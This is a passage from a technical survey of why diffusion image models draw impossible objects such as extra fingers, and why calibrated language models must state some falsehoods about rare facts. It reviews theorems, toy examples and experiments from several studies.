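They explain only part of it. For U-Nets trained on 30,000 faces, the theory's predictions of which starting noises would lead to disagreement had a rank correlation of just 0.33 with the results, and the actual differences were much larger than predicted. The theory also cannot explain why networks stop copying individual images as the dataset grows, because a linear denoiser can't copy them in the first place. Wang and colleagues present the theory as a baseline and acknowledge that it leaves out the biases of particular architectures.

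### How the two accounts fit together

Selective underfitting identifies where the loss does not constrain a network, and the architectural theories describe what the network does there. Song and colleagues say that the mechanism outside the shells remains unclear, but their comparison of architectures suggests that design is part of it. At the same training loss, U-Nets with more convolution generated better images than transformers, although transformers reached a low loss with less computation.

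Dodson and colleagues suggest a link between the accounts at low noise. If each output pixel depends only on a small patch, the network's task is to denoise patches, and its training data contain far more patches than images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, but 51 million 3 by 3 patches of only 27 numbers each. A noisy image can therefore be far from every training image while each of its patches is close to many training patches. Much of the region that Song and colleagues call untrained would then be close to what a local denoiser was trained on.

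The accounts conflict over what happens inside the shells. At high noise levels, a denoiser that sees only small patches cannot tell which training image a noisy input came from, so it must miss the exact optimum inside the shells too. The small U-Net trained on 100,000 faces did miss it, while the largest SiT seems to have come much closer. The answer probably depends on the network's size, training time and architecture.

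The most useful account also depends on the noise level. The average image and the correlations describe the denoiser well at high noise, and locality describes it well at low noise, but neither account is enough in between. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that generation can pass through a rapid transition at which local denoisers must fail, even if they work before and after it. In the experiments that exchanged networks or replaced added noise, the middle of the process was also decisive, although the three studies define the middle differently. Dodson and colleagues say they cannot yet explain theoretically why generalisation arises mainly there.

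## Why do image generators draw impossible objects?

When a trained network departs from the exact optimum, the result may be a new face or a hand with six fingers. *RODS* (2025) also shows hands with missing fingers, abnormal palms, or the right number of fingers in an impossible arrangement. How often such errors occur depends heavily on the model and the prompt. *PoseDreamer* (2026) reports faulty hands in 3 of 100 inspected pictures of people generated with the FLUX image model, after automatic filtering had removed most mistakes. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* reports errors in 77% of images from Stable Diffusion XL, but the prompt was chosen because it produced such errors.

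Researchers have offered three main explanations: the network smooths over sharp boundaries in the data, parts of the image that are far apart develop too independently of each other, or the network has learned the rules for small parts but not for whole objects.

### Samples that stop between clusters

Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then generated 100 million samples from the model. A sample counts as a hallucination if it is more than six standard deviations from every centre. The original curves would produce only 0.2 such numbers on average in 100 million draws. The model produced samples throughout the gaps between the curves, though fewer farther from the centres. They call this mode interpolation, where a mode is a cluster in the data.

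At low noise, the true score changes abruptly in the middle of a gap, so a number just below 1.5 should move to 1 and a number just above it to 2. The network learned a gradual transition instead, most visibly in the last 20 of the 1,000 steps. When the researchers generated samples using the true score instead of the network, none landed in the gaps.

An example with training points at −1 and +1 shows how smoothing leaves a sample between the two training points. Generation without added noise follows dz/dσ = (z − D)/σ, where D is the denoiser's output. Suppose a network matches the exact denoiser, tanh(z/σ²), down to σ = 0.8 but gets no steeper below that, so it computes tanh(z/0.64) at every lower noise level. The table shows the path of a sample that is at z = 0.05 when σ = 0.8.

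| Noise level σ | Position with the exact denoiser | Position with the smoothed denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

The exact denoiser takes the sample to 1 as the noise falls to zero. With the smoothed denoiser, the sample has reached only 0.22 when the noise is almost gone. If the program then goes straight to zero noise, it replaces the sample with the denoiser's output, 0.34, which is still in the gap. About 7% of all samples would be between −0.5 and 0.5 at σ = 0.05, compared with almost none with the exact denoiser. The example is cruder than a real network, because the smoothed denoiser also leaves the other samples near 0.9 or −0.9 instead of 1 or −1.

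Fewer samples land in wider gaps. When Aithal and colleagues moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples landed between it and its neighbour than between the clusters at 1 and 2. The toy example shows the same effect when the training points are at −2 and +2. With the denoiser again frozen at σ = 0.8, the sample that starts at 0.05 reaches about 1.8 by σ = 0.05, because the denoiser's output rises more steeply around the middle. Aithal and colleagues also found fewer interpolated samples when they used more training data or more generation steps.

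In two dimensions, the researchers used 100,000 points from 25 clusters in a square grid. Samples appeared between neighbouring clusters. When they rotated the grid into a diamond, clusters on the same horizontal line were no longer nearest neighbours, so no samples appeared along the lines between them.

Bhosale and colleagues tested the cause more directly by deliberately making the score smoother. On a similar set of three clusters, a stronger penalty on large weights smoothed the learned score and put more samples in the gaps, as did a smaller training set. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on photographs, the same kind of penalty sharply reduced copying. A change that reduces copying can therefore also produce impossible samples, depending on the data.

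Bhosale and colleagues also prove that the model's density at a distance δ from a dense region of the data is at least C·exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2), where C is the lowest density at the region's edge, S limits the size of the score and L limits its steepness. A model with a small, smooth score must therefore give impossible outputs some probability. A steeper score may not remove them, because the result sets only a minimum for the density. In their experiments, a training term that encourages steeper scores, mainly at low noise, reduced hallucinations by at most about a quarter.

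### Squares and fingers

Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 64 by 64 pixel images divided into three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape appeared in an image with probability 1/2, and never more than once. About 5% of the images the model generated contained two shapes of the same kind.

In these images the model drew two complete squares, whereas averaging the pixels of a picture with a square at the top and one with a square at the bottom would give two half-bright squares. Aithal and colleagues therefore place the interpolation in the network's internal representation. They applied t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to the narrowest layer of their U-Net. In the plot, images with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. This is weak evidence about the cause, since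 t-SNE distorts distances and an image with both features would plausibly lie between the two groups however it arose.

The researchers also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands taken against a white background. Some generated hands had missing fingers, and others had six to eight. The researchers regard this as mode interpolation in real images, but they support the claim mainly by analogy with the two squares and by the performance of a filter.

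The filter uses the network's successive estimates of the finished image. These estimates soon stabilize for a valid sample but keep changing for a sample in a gap. The filter computes their variance over a chosen range of steps and rejects samples with high variance.

| Dataset | Hallucinations removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
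| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The researchers labelled 88 hand images as correct and 40 as faulty. At the rates in the table, the filter would reduce the share of faulty hands from 31% to about 10%. That is useful, but it doesn't identify what causes the faults, because changing estimates show only that the network had not settled on one picture.

Errors can also build up when a model learns from generated images. Aithal and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the previous one, and the share of images with duplicate shapes grew rapidly. In the grid data, the 25 clusters had almost merged into one by the twentieth generation. Filtering each generation's output slowed the deterioration.

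### Are extra fingers really interpolations?

Interpolation in pixel space does not explain extra fingers, for the same reason it does not explain the squares. A blend of two hands would have faint, transparent fingers, but the generated fingers look solid. Interpolation in the number of fingers cannot explain them either, because if every training hand has five fingers, every average of those counts is five.

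The remaining explanation is interpolation between positions. One training hand may have a finger where another has a gap, and a network that interpolates between the two poses may draw the fingers of both. This fits the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose models learned only from images with six dots but drew images with four to nine. However, this explanation is much less precise than the one about numbers on a line, and it is hard to distinguish from the claim that parts of the image develop independently.

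Interpolation does not always produce an error. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) cites earlier work that used it to generate desired combinations of attributes missing from the training data.

Later tests on hands partly support the smoothing explanation. Bhosale and colleagues found that errors in the learned score correlated with the number of faulty hands, with an R² of 0.44, so more than half of the variation remained unexplained. The true score for photographs of hands is unknown, so any such comparison has to use a substitute calculated from training images.

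Fu and colleagues trained models on 5,050 photographs of five-fingered hands and on 30,000 images of simple shapes. They varied the number of generation steps. If interpolated samples cause the errors, using more steps should reduce the errors, as it did for Aithal and colleagues' clusters.

| Generation method | Wrong number of shapes | Wrong number of fingers | Other serious faults in hands |
|---|---|---|---|
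| Fast sampler, 25 steps | 3.5% | 13.0% | 18.1% |
| Fast sampler, 100 steps | 2.3% | 14.6% | 10.6% |
| Standard sampler, 1,000 steps | 0.6% | 10.8% | 2.4% |

Going from 25 to 100 sampling steps helped with shapes but not with finger counts, although the hands improved in other ways. The standard sampler did best on everything, but it also adds fresh noise at each step, so the number of steps may not be the reason. Fu and colleagues saw similar trends in Stable Diffusion 3.5, a large text-to-image model. FID, an image quality score, closely tracked blur and distortion but not finger counts.

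*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* examines the image instead of the path that led to it. The paper estimates how many independent small changes the model could make to a generated hand. This number, the local intrinsic dimension, was higher for faulty hands and identified them better than the trajectory filter did, even when the filter used the best possible range of steps. The paper suggests that the model treats the number of fingers as something that can vary, like the angle of the hand.

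They then steered generation towards images with a lower local dimension. The rate of faulty hands fell from 29.3% to 9.0% and that of faulty faces from 8.2% to 4.2%, while FID hardly changed. On Stable Diffusion XL, errors fell from 77% to 53% in a sample of 64 images, but no single setting worked for every image. The result is good evidence that the network has failed to learn that hands have a fixed number of fingers. It does not rule out smoothing, because the researchers show that their correction also moves samples towards the nearest peak in the model's distribution.

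### Limbs that develop separately

Kamb and Ganguli attribute extra limbs to locality. Their convolutional networks, trained on small pictures of clothing, produced trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. The formula for the best local denoiser, which assembles images as mosaics of training patches, produced the same errors from the same starting noise.

This is strong evidence that smoothing isn't necessary to produce an impossible limb, because the formula contains no smoothing by a network. In roughly the last 30% of the process, each pixel depends only on a window less than about 5 pixels wide, and nothing depends on the total number of legs, so two regions a few pixels apart can each turn into a trouser leg.

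The timing is less certain. The windows are large early in generation, when the broad layout forms, so the layout must still be ambiguous when they shrink. In Aithal and colleagues' dataset of shapes, however, images had generally stabilised after the first 300 of 1,000 steps. According to *RODS*, faulty samples often start to deviate midway through generation. But the correction based on local dimension acts only near the end and still prevents most hand errors, so finger counts can evidently change late.

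### Small rules before large ones

In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on what the network has had enough data to learn. They used artificial grammars like the one for strings of eight symbols described earlier. In such a grammar, a hidden symbol expands into a group of lower-level symbols, each of these expands again, and the last level is the visible string. Each symbol has m possible expansions, which they call synonyms.

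A network can learn that two groups are synonyms because they occur in the same contexts. To do so, it has to detect a correlation between a visible symbol and groups elsewhere in the string. The size of this correlation is about 1/√(v³m^(ℓ+2)), where v is the number of symbols at each level and ℓ is the level of the rule. Chance variation in a sample of P strings is about 1/√(v²mP). The correlation exceeds the chance variation once P is larger than

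P ≈ v·m^(ℓ+1)

Each higher level therefore needs m times as many examples as the one below it. The lowest rules are an exception and need only about v·m examples, since the network can memorise which groups are allowed. The grammar with eight-symbol strings has v = 16 and m = 4, so its three levels need about 64, 1,024 and 4,096 examples.

As predicted, the generated strings obeyed the lowest rules first and the highest last as the training set grew. The order was the same when every training step used new strings, so it does not depend on seeing the same examples repeatedly.

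Models trained on real data learn in a similar order. Favero and colleagues trained a text diffusion model on about 10 billion tokens. After 100 million tokens it produced disconnected words, after a billion it produced plausible phrases in incoherent sentences, and by the end its text was coherent over longer stretches. An image model trained on ImageNet first produced textures, then parts of objects, and finally whole scenes. When it was producing parts but not yet coherent objects, it had seen each training image at most once, so copying cannot have affected the result.

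On this account, a six-fingered hand is like a string with correct groups in a wrong combination. A finger is a small, common pattern, while the number of fingers is a property of the whole hand. However, photographs are much less regular than the grammar, and the experiments on real images measured general coherence, not limbs or fingers specifically.

Fu and colleagues reduced these errors in a way that fits this explanation, by training a network to generate each hand together with its mask, a silhouette without texture. With the fast sampler and 100 steps, wrong finger counts fell from 14.6% to 10.5%, and other serious faults fell from 10.6% to 2.3%. The silhouette presumably makes the overall structure easier to learn. However, FID got worse, rising from 25 to 35.

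### More data, longer training and wider receptive fields

The three explanations lead to different expectations about how to reduce errors.

| Change | Smoothed score | Excess locality | Rules learned from small to large |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | Fewer errors | Little effect on errors in the whole | Fewer errors, with the largest structures improving last |
| Longer training | Fewer errors as the score sharpens, then copying | Little effect if the architecture sets the windows | Fewer errors if there are enough data, otherwise copying |
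| Wider receptive fields | Little direct effect | Fewer errors | Necessary for large structures but not sufficient |

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the best test of wider receptive fields in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*. They studied images in which every symbol is well formed but the combination breaks a rule, such as generated road signs with meaningless lettering. All their networks could use the whole image.

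In one dataset, each image showed 16 parentheses, with an even number of each kind. A U-Net with attention soon drew clear parentheses, but only half of its images obeyed the rule, as expected by chance. Further training did not raise this share. When each image had 8 parentheses and the training set contained half of all valid images, the network eventually copied many training images, but 25% of its output still broke the rule.

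Each image in the other dataset showed four handwritten digits, with the top two adding up to the same number as the bottom two. The networks trained on 470 of the 670 valid combinations. By the end of training, about 90% of the diffusion transformer's images and 20.6% of the U-Net's satisfied the rule, compared with 6.7% for random digits. But fewer than 0.5% showed a valid combination from outside the training set, so the transformer had learned which combinations to copy rather than how to add.

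Lu and colleagues also measured how much the output for each digit depended on that digit's own part of the input. In the U-Net, that part accounted for more than 75% of the dependence throughout training. In the transformer, the share started high and fell between 30,000 and 50,000 steps, just as the network began to reproduce valid combinations. A wide receptive field therefore let the networks use distant regions, but they learned to use them mainly for copying.

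The even-number rule is particularly hard to learn because any two parentheses are statistically independent. Seeing one doesn't help the network denoise another, and the rule is visible only in all 16 together. Favero and colleagues' account predicts failure here too, since their mechanism needs correlations between smaller groups. When Finn and colleagues trained a network on coloured blocks whose colours were correlated across the image, attention did make the blocks much more consistent. Wider receptive fields seem to help when the data contain simpler correlations that the network can use to learn the rule.

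Rules about real objects probably lie between these cases. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) cites an experiment in which diffusion models learned that longer bars have longer shadows, but not the exact relationship in the training images. It also cites an experiment in which models had difficulty with rules based on logical operations such as AND and XOR.

Smoothing explains the errors on clusters of numbers well, but it is the weakest of the three explanations for errors in limbs. Locality explains the particular errors in individual pictures from small convolutional networks. Incomplete learning of large-scale rules is a more plausible explanation for larger networks with attention, because these networks can compare distant regions and still make errors in the overall structure.

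### Errors where the data are thin

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) argues that errors in world models come mainly from poor coverage in the training data. A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, usually as video, so that a robot or game-playing program can plan ahead. A hallucination here is a plausible prediction that doesn't match what happens.

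Hansen and Wang trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, including games and robot control. They found three kinds of failure. The model could misrepresent the starting scene, ignore the chosen action, or predict an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong. In one example of the first kind, the model redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data, an error closer to copying than to interpolation.

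On four tasks that they mapped in detail, errors were concentrated in situations that were rare in the training data. They also devised three warning signals that can be computed without the correct answer. One measures how much predictions vary when the model starts from different random noise. On 9,000 unseen sequences, each signal's rank correlation with the actual error was about 0.80 in absolute value. The signals predicted error better than the number of training frames for a task, a cruder measure of coverage.

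Changing the data gives more direct evidence. Sampling every task equally often, instead of every frame, improved predictions and lowered all three signals. Hansen and Wang then collected 50 recordings for each of ten new tasks, using several methods, and measured how well a program could plan with the retrained model.

| Added recordings | Planning score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| No actions taken | 0.16 |
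| Random actions | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen where the warning signal was high | 0.33 |
| Human play | 0.36 |
| All sources combined | 0.39 |

A program that acted at random, without a model, scored 0.12. Recordings without actions made the new scenes look much more accurate but made planning worse, so the extra data have to cover the consequences of actions as well as the appearance of the scene. The tasks were simulated and the model was fairly small, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results hold for real robots or much larger networks.

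Gaps in the training data are unlikely to be the whole explanation for still images. Fu and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 images, each with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, so the data covered the possible combinations thoroughly. Even with the best sampler, about one generated image in 160 had the wrong number of shapes.

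## Must a language model that fits its training data state falsehoods?

Language models also make errors on facts that rarely appear in their training data. A training corpus may mention a person's birthday once or not at all, yet the model produces a date when asked. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model whose probabilities match the source in a fairly weak sense must produce such falsehoods at some minimum rate, even if every training text is true.

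Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict from other facts. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from rules, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model should get them wrong.

### Facts that appear once

The missing mass is the share of the source's statements whose facts are absent from the training data. Nobody can measure it directly, but the Good–Turing method estimates it from the training data alone, by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once by the total number of statements.

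Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, with one statement for each of 200 people and eight for each of 100 famous people. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 do not contain that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source is also a random one, so it too has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that is not in the corpus.

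The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. In this example, two thirds of the people appear only once. In their summary of the result, Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The first figure is easy to misread as a share of people, but the denominator in their theorem is the number of training examples.

### From missing facts to false statements

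A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For language models, Kalai and Vempala group the statements that a model produces with equal probability. The model is calibrated if it produces the statements in each group as often, in total, as the source does. Different wordings of the same fact count as one statement.

If the missing mass is 20%, a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to statements absent from its training data. It could give them less only by grouping some unseen true statements with the training facts, but nothing in the data shows which unseen statements are true. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so if the model spreads this 20% evenly, it states a false birthday 20% × 364/365 = 19.9% of the time.

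In its simplest form, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%,

rate of false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 300·|F|/|H| − 7/√n

Here M is the Good–Turing estimate, |F| and |H| are the numbers of true and false statements of the relevant kind, and n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration, which runs from 0 to 1, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the source's, after averaging the source's probabilities within each group.

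The third term is small only if falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82, so this version of the bound is useless for them. The bound is better suited to statements about who ate what, where and when, which have far more false versions. If half of such statements appeared only once in the training data, as Kalai and Vempala imagine, a calibrated model would invent about half of the ones it produces. They also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than M, so no general lower bound can be much higher than M.

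The theorem does not explain some of the best-known hallucinations, in which chatbots have invented books, articles and court cases. A published article usually appears many times on the web, in other papers' references and on its authors' pages, so few references are singletons. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause of these hallucinations.

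The theorem also assumes regularity, meaning that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training data. A weaker version allows some unseen statements to be up to r times as likely as the average, but multiplies the third term by r. Predictable habits break the assumption. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the pattern and be right about days that are missing from its data.

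### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

A later theorem by Kalai and colleagues covers errors of every kind, and it does apply to birthdays. It compares generating text with the simpler task of deciding whether a given text is valid.

Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The test for the simpler task takes half its texts from the source, which produces only valid ones, and half at random from E. Any language model can take this test. It labels a text valid if its probability p̂(x) for that text is above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of texts that it labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err is the probability that it generates an error, then

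err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ, where δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

The set A consists of the texts that the model labels valid. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces texts in A and how often the source does.

In the proof, 2·err_iiv equals the share of E that lies inside A plus the source's probability for texts outside A, because the model mislabels errors inside A and valid texts outside A. Each error inside A has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates errors inside A with probability at least equal to that share. The source's probability for texts outside A is at most the model's probability for them plus δ. The valid texts outside A each have a model probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability under the model is at most |V|/|E|. Everything else that the model generates outside A is an error. Combining these bounds gives the theorem.

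When the model responds to prompts, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so this term is only about 0.005.

The next table applies the theorem to four simple models. Suppose 20% of the questions are about people missing from the training data, and the source always gives the correct date.

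| Model | 2·err_iiv | δ | Minimum error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for people in the data, random date for others | 0.20 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.199 |
| Correct for people in the data, "I don't know" for others | 0.20 | 0.20 | none | 0 |
| "I don't know" for everyone | 1 | 1 | none | 0 |
| Random date for everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The model that gives everyone a random date has a δ of zero but is almost always wrong. A model can therefore be calibrated in this sense without being accurate.

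For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the theorem into a bound based on singletons. For birthdays, with at least 99% probability, err is at least (singleton share) − 2/364 − δ − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The last term is large unless N is huge. If the singleton share is 20% and δ = 0, the bound implies an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The error rate is therefore approximately bounded below by the singleton share only when the dataset is very large.

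### Why training makes δ small

Suppose a model gives the texts in A more probability than the source does. Multiply its probabilities for those texts by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss changes by

−p(A)·log s + log(1 − p̂(A) + s·p̂(A))

At s = 1, the derivative of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller s would reduce the loss, so the model is not at a local minimum.

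A model that abstains only on people missing from its training data gives their true birthdays a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite. If it instead gives "I don't know" 99% of the probability and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the 365 dates, its loss on each true date is 10.5, compared with 5.9 for a model that spreads all its probability evenly over the dates. When training text always states a date, the loss therefore penalises abstention heavily, even though abstaining would avoid every false statement.

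The argument assumes that the network can make this adjustment and that training has found it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) proves more generally that a model is calibrated if and only if there is no easy way to improve its loss. It then assumes that next-word training brings language models close to this condition. The assumption is plausible, but adjusting the probability of a whole answer requires changing many next-token probabilities, and a network may not be able to make all of those changes.

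OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with the argument. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after next-word training and less so after reinforcement learning. But Kalai and Vempala point out that their theorem uses a different kind of calibration. That kind is often impossible to measure, because a single fact can be worded in an enormous number of ways.

### What the loss contributes and what the model contributes

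Fitting the training data does not by itself force a model to state falsehoods. The document-repeating model fits its data perfectly, but it is too badly calibrated for the theorem to imply that it must state any. With a missing mass of 20%, the model produces training statements all the time, while the source produces them only 80% of the time, so δ is 0.20, which lowers the theorem's minimum falsehood rate to zero.

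Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", which have been trained to predict the next word but have not yet had post-training. A program that answered questions using a database of questions and answers or a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. In a talk on this work, coauthor Santosh Vempala said post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero. Whether it does so in practice depends partly on how developers grade answers.

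The loss therefore explains why a model trained to predict the next word neither abstains nor only copies its training data. It has to give some probability to text outside that data, as the network that drew a blue square did. Whether the new text is true depends on the kind of fact and on how the model generalises. A model cannot work out an unseen birthday by generalising, but a model that has learned to add can correctly answer sums it has never seen.

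The term err_iiv depends on the particular model, so it also covers errors that better generalisation would avoid. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two. In both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the last two words are "out of", so the model must continue both sentences in the same way. If the sentences are equally common, it will produce the wrong one of "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

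The same problem can affect large models. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that there were two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to the model rather than to the data. For such errors, their theorem supports the view that hallucinations come from what a network learned.

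Under similar assumptions, Das and Srivastava show that a model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. So making a model less calibrated does not necessarily make it more truthful.

### An experiment on singletons and calibration

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They repeated facts according to a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts are very common and most are rare, and varied its shape to change the share of facts that appeared only once.

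The simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact was an entry from the film database IMDb listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 entries and generated 10,000 more. As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated entries that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to 50%.

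An error rate of 50% with only singletons is consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration also rose, which lowers the minimum error rate the theorem sets. Models that predicted from more than one previous item memorised better and made fewer errors on the same kind of data, so the singleton share alone does not determine the error rate.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the model by counting some training examples more than once. In some cases, giving extra weight to about 6% of the examples halved the share of false entries, while the singleton share stayed the same. The extra weight moved probability towards facts that the model had seen. Errors therefore fell as miscalibration rose, whereas the two had risen together before the intervention.

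They repeated the test by further training older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. The singleton share ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower shares led to fewer false statements.

The researchers trained T5-Small on data with a singleton share of about 28% and repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. The rate of false statements fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed near its earlier level, while it kept improving in a model trained without the repetition.

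The timing had opposite effects in the two kinds of model.

| When the repeated examples appeared | T5 models | GPT-2 models |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of training | Little effect | Fewer false statements (8–10%) |
| At the end of training | Fewer false statements | More false statements |
| At both times | Little effect | Little effect |

The theorem does not predict this pattern. It sets only a minimum rate of false statements, which a model can always exceed, so an increase does not refute it. But the result does mean that making a model less calibrated does not reliably make it more truthful. Modern chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2, where the benefit of miscalibration was small and depended on early repetition.

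The experiments are good evidence that rare facts lead to more errors, but Miao and Kearns write that the coefficients in the inequality varied too much between models and datasets to test its exact form. The facts were simple and structured, and the language models were small by current standards. Repetition may make a model mention the repeated facts too often, and the researchers leave open whether it would harm skills that depend on rules, such as arithmetic.

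### The argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion without using statistics. They represent the truth as a computable function f that gives one correct answer to every question. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor introduced to compare the sizes of infinite sets. It lists the models in some enumerable class as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of a model's training separately. It also lists all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines f, which gives the correct answers, so that the correct answer to each question sᵢ differs from hᵢ's answer. Every model in the list is therefore wrong about at least one question, whatever its architecture or training data. A small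 change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof has little to do with ordinary errors, because its correct answers are defined to contradict the models. It gives no reason to expect mistakes about birthdays or any other particular subject, and it gives no error rate. Because each question has only one correct answer, "I don't know" usually counts as a hallucination. The database program that Kalai and colleagues describe is therefore not a counterexample under this definition.

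Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof but reject the practical conclusion. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. For example, if users ask a question k characters long with probability 1/2^k, a model that is wrong about every question longer than 30 characters is wrong about infinitely many possible questions, but only about one in a billion of the questions users ask. They prove that enough good training data can make the probability of an error as small as one likes, given some prior knowledge of how long the questions are.

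They are right about the diagonal argument, but their result is less reassuring than it may seem. Because they assume no structure in the truth, "enough" data must cover nearly all the questions that users are likely to ask; that is, the missing mass must be close to zero. This condition fails for arbitrary facts that appear once in a corpus or not at all.

### Errors about facts that are in the data

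Another objection is that the singleton results misidentify the cause of hallucination. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, point out that the calibration assumption forces a model to give probability to unseen facts. They instead study a "closed world", in which every statement outside the training data counts as false. A model could then be informative without hallucinating by accepting the known facts and rejecting everything else, but they show that limited memory prevents this.

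In this theory, a model stores n random facts and gives any statement a confidence score between 0 and 1. When facts are a tiny share of all plausible statements, the memory required per fact is the KL divergence between the score distributions of facts and non-facts. A model that accepts every fact and a share ε of non-facts therefore needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact.

A model therefore needs about 10 bits per fact to accept only one in a thousand non-facts, and one more bit per fact for each further halving of that error rate. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, a model with 10 bits per fact still accepts about a thousand falsehoods for each fact it has stored.

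Guo and Li also find the best strategy for a model with limited memory when its scores are judged by cross-entropy. The model should give all facts the same high confidence, and give each non-fact either that confidence or zero. It therefore does best by assigning high confidence to some falsehoods rather than moderate confidence to everything. Small transformers trained on random strings showed this tendency, as did larger language models that Guo and Li trained further on real book identification numbers (ISBNs).

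This is a more plausible explanation for invented references than missing mass, since a reference can appear many times in the data and still compete with everything else for memory. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) also distinguishes a fact's presence in the training set from a model's ability to recall it, but presents compression as one of several mechanisms. The objection applies mainly to the singleton bound. The classification theorem already covers memory errors, because a model that cannot distinguish stored facts from similar falsehoods has a high err_iiv.

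### New statements that are true

Under the regularity assumption, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If true ones are also extremely rare, a model can almost never produce a true statement that is missing from its data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that this rules out scientific discovery. Researchers routinely find some untested ideas more plausible than others.

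Kalai and Vempala can reply that their theorem was not meant for such statements, since it excludes facts that follow from rules. Uzunoglu and colleagues think that discoveries fit neither category well, because they often begin as guesses that existing data support but do not settle. They therefore add a "frontier" of statements whose probability of being true, given the training data, lies between α and β. If α is 10% and β is 50%, a model that draws on the frontier should produce between one and nine falsehoods there for every discovery.

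In this version, the expected share of discoveries in a model's output is also at most β times the singleton share, up to small corrections for calibration and sample size. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the connection between singletons and discoveries by training models from two families to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and DNA sequence changes with specified effects. They counted a discovery only if the output exactly matched an answer published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons led to more discoveries, though the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

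If this holds more widely, repeating training examples to suppress falsehoods, as Miao and Kearns did, could also suppress some true statements that nobody has made before.

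## Can a model produce new samples without producing false ones?

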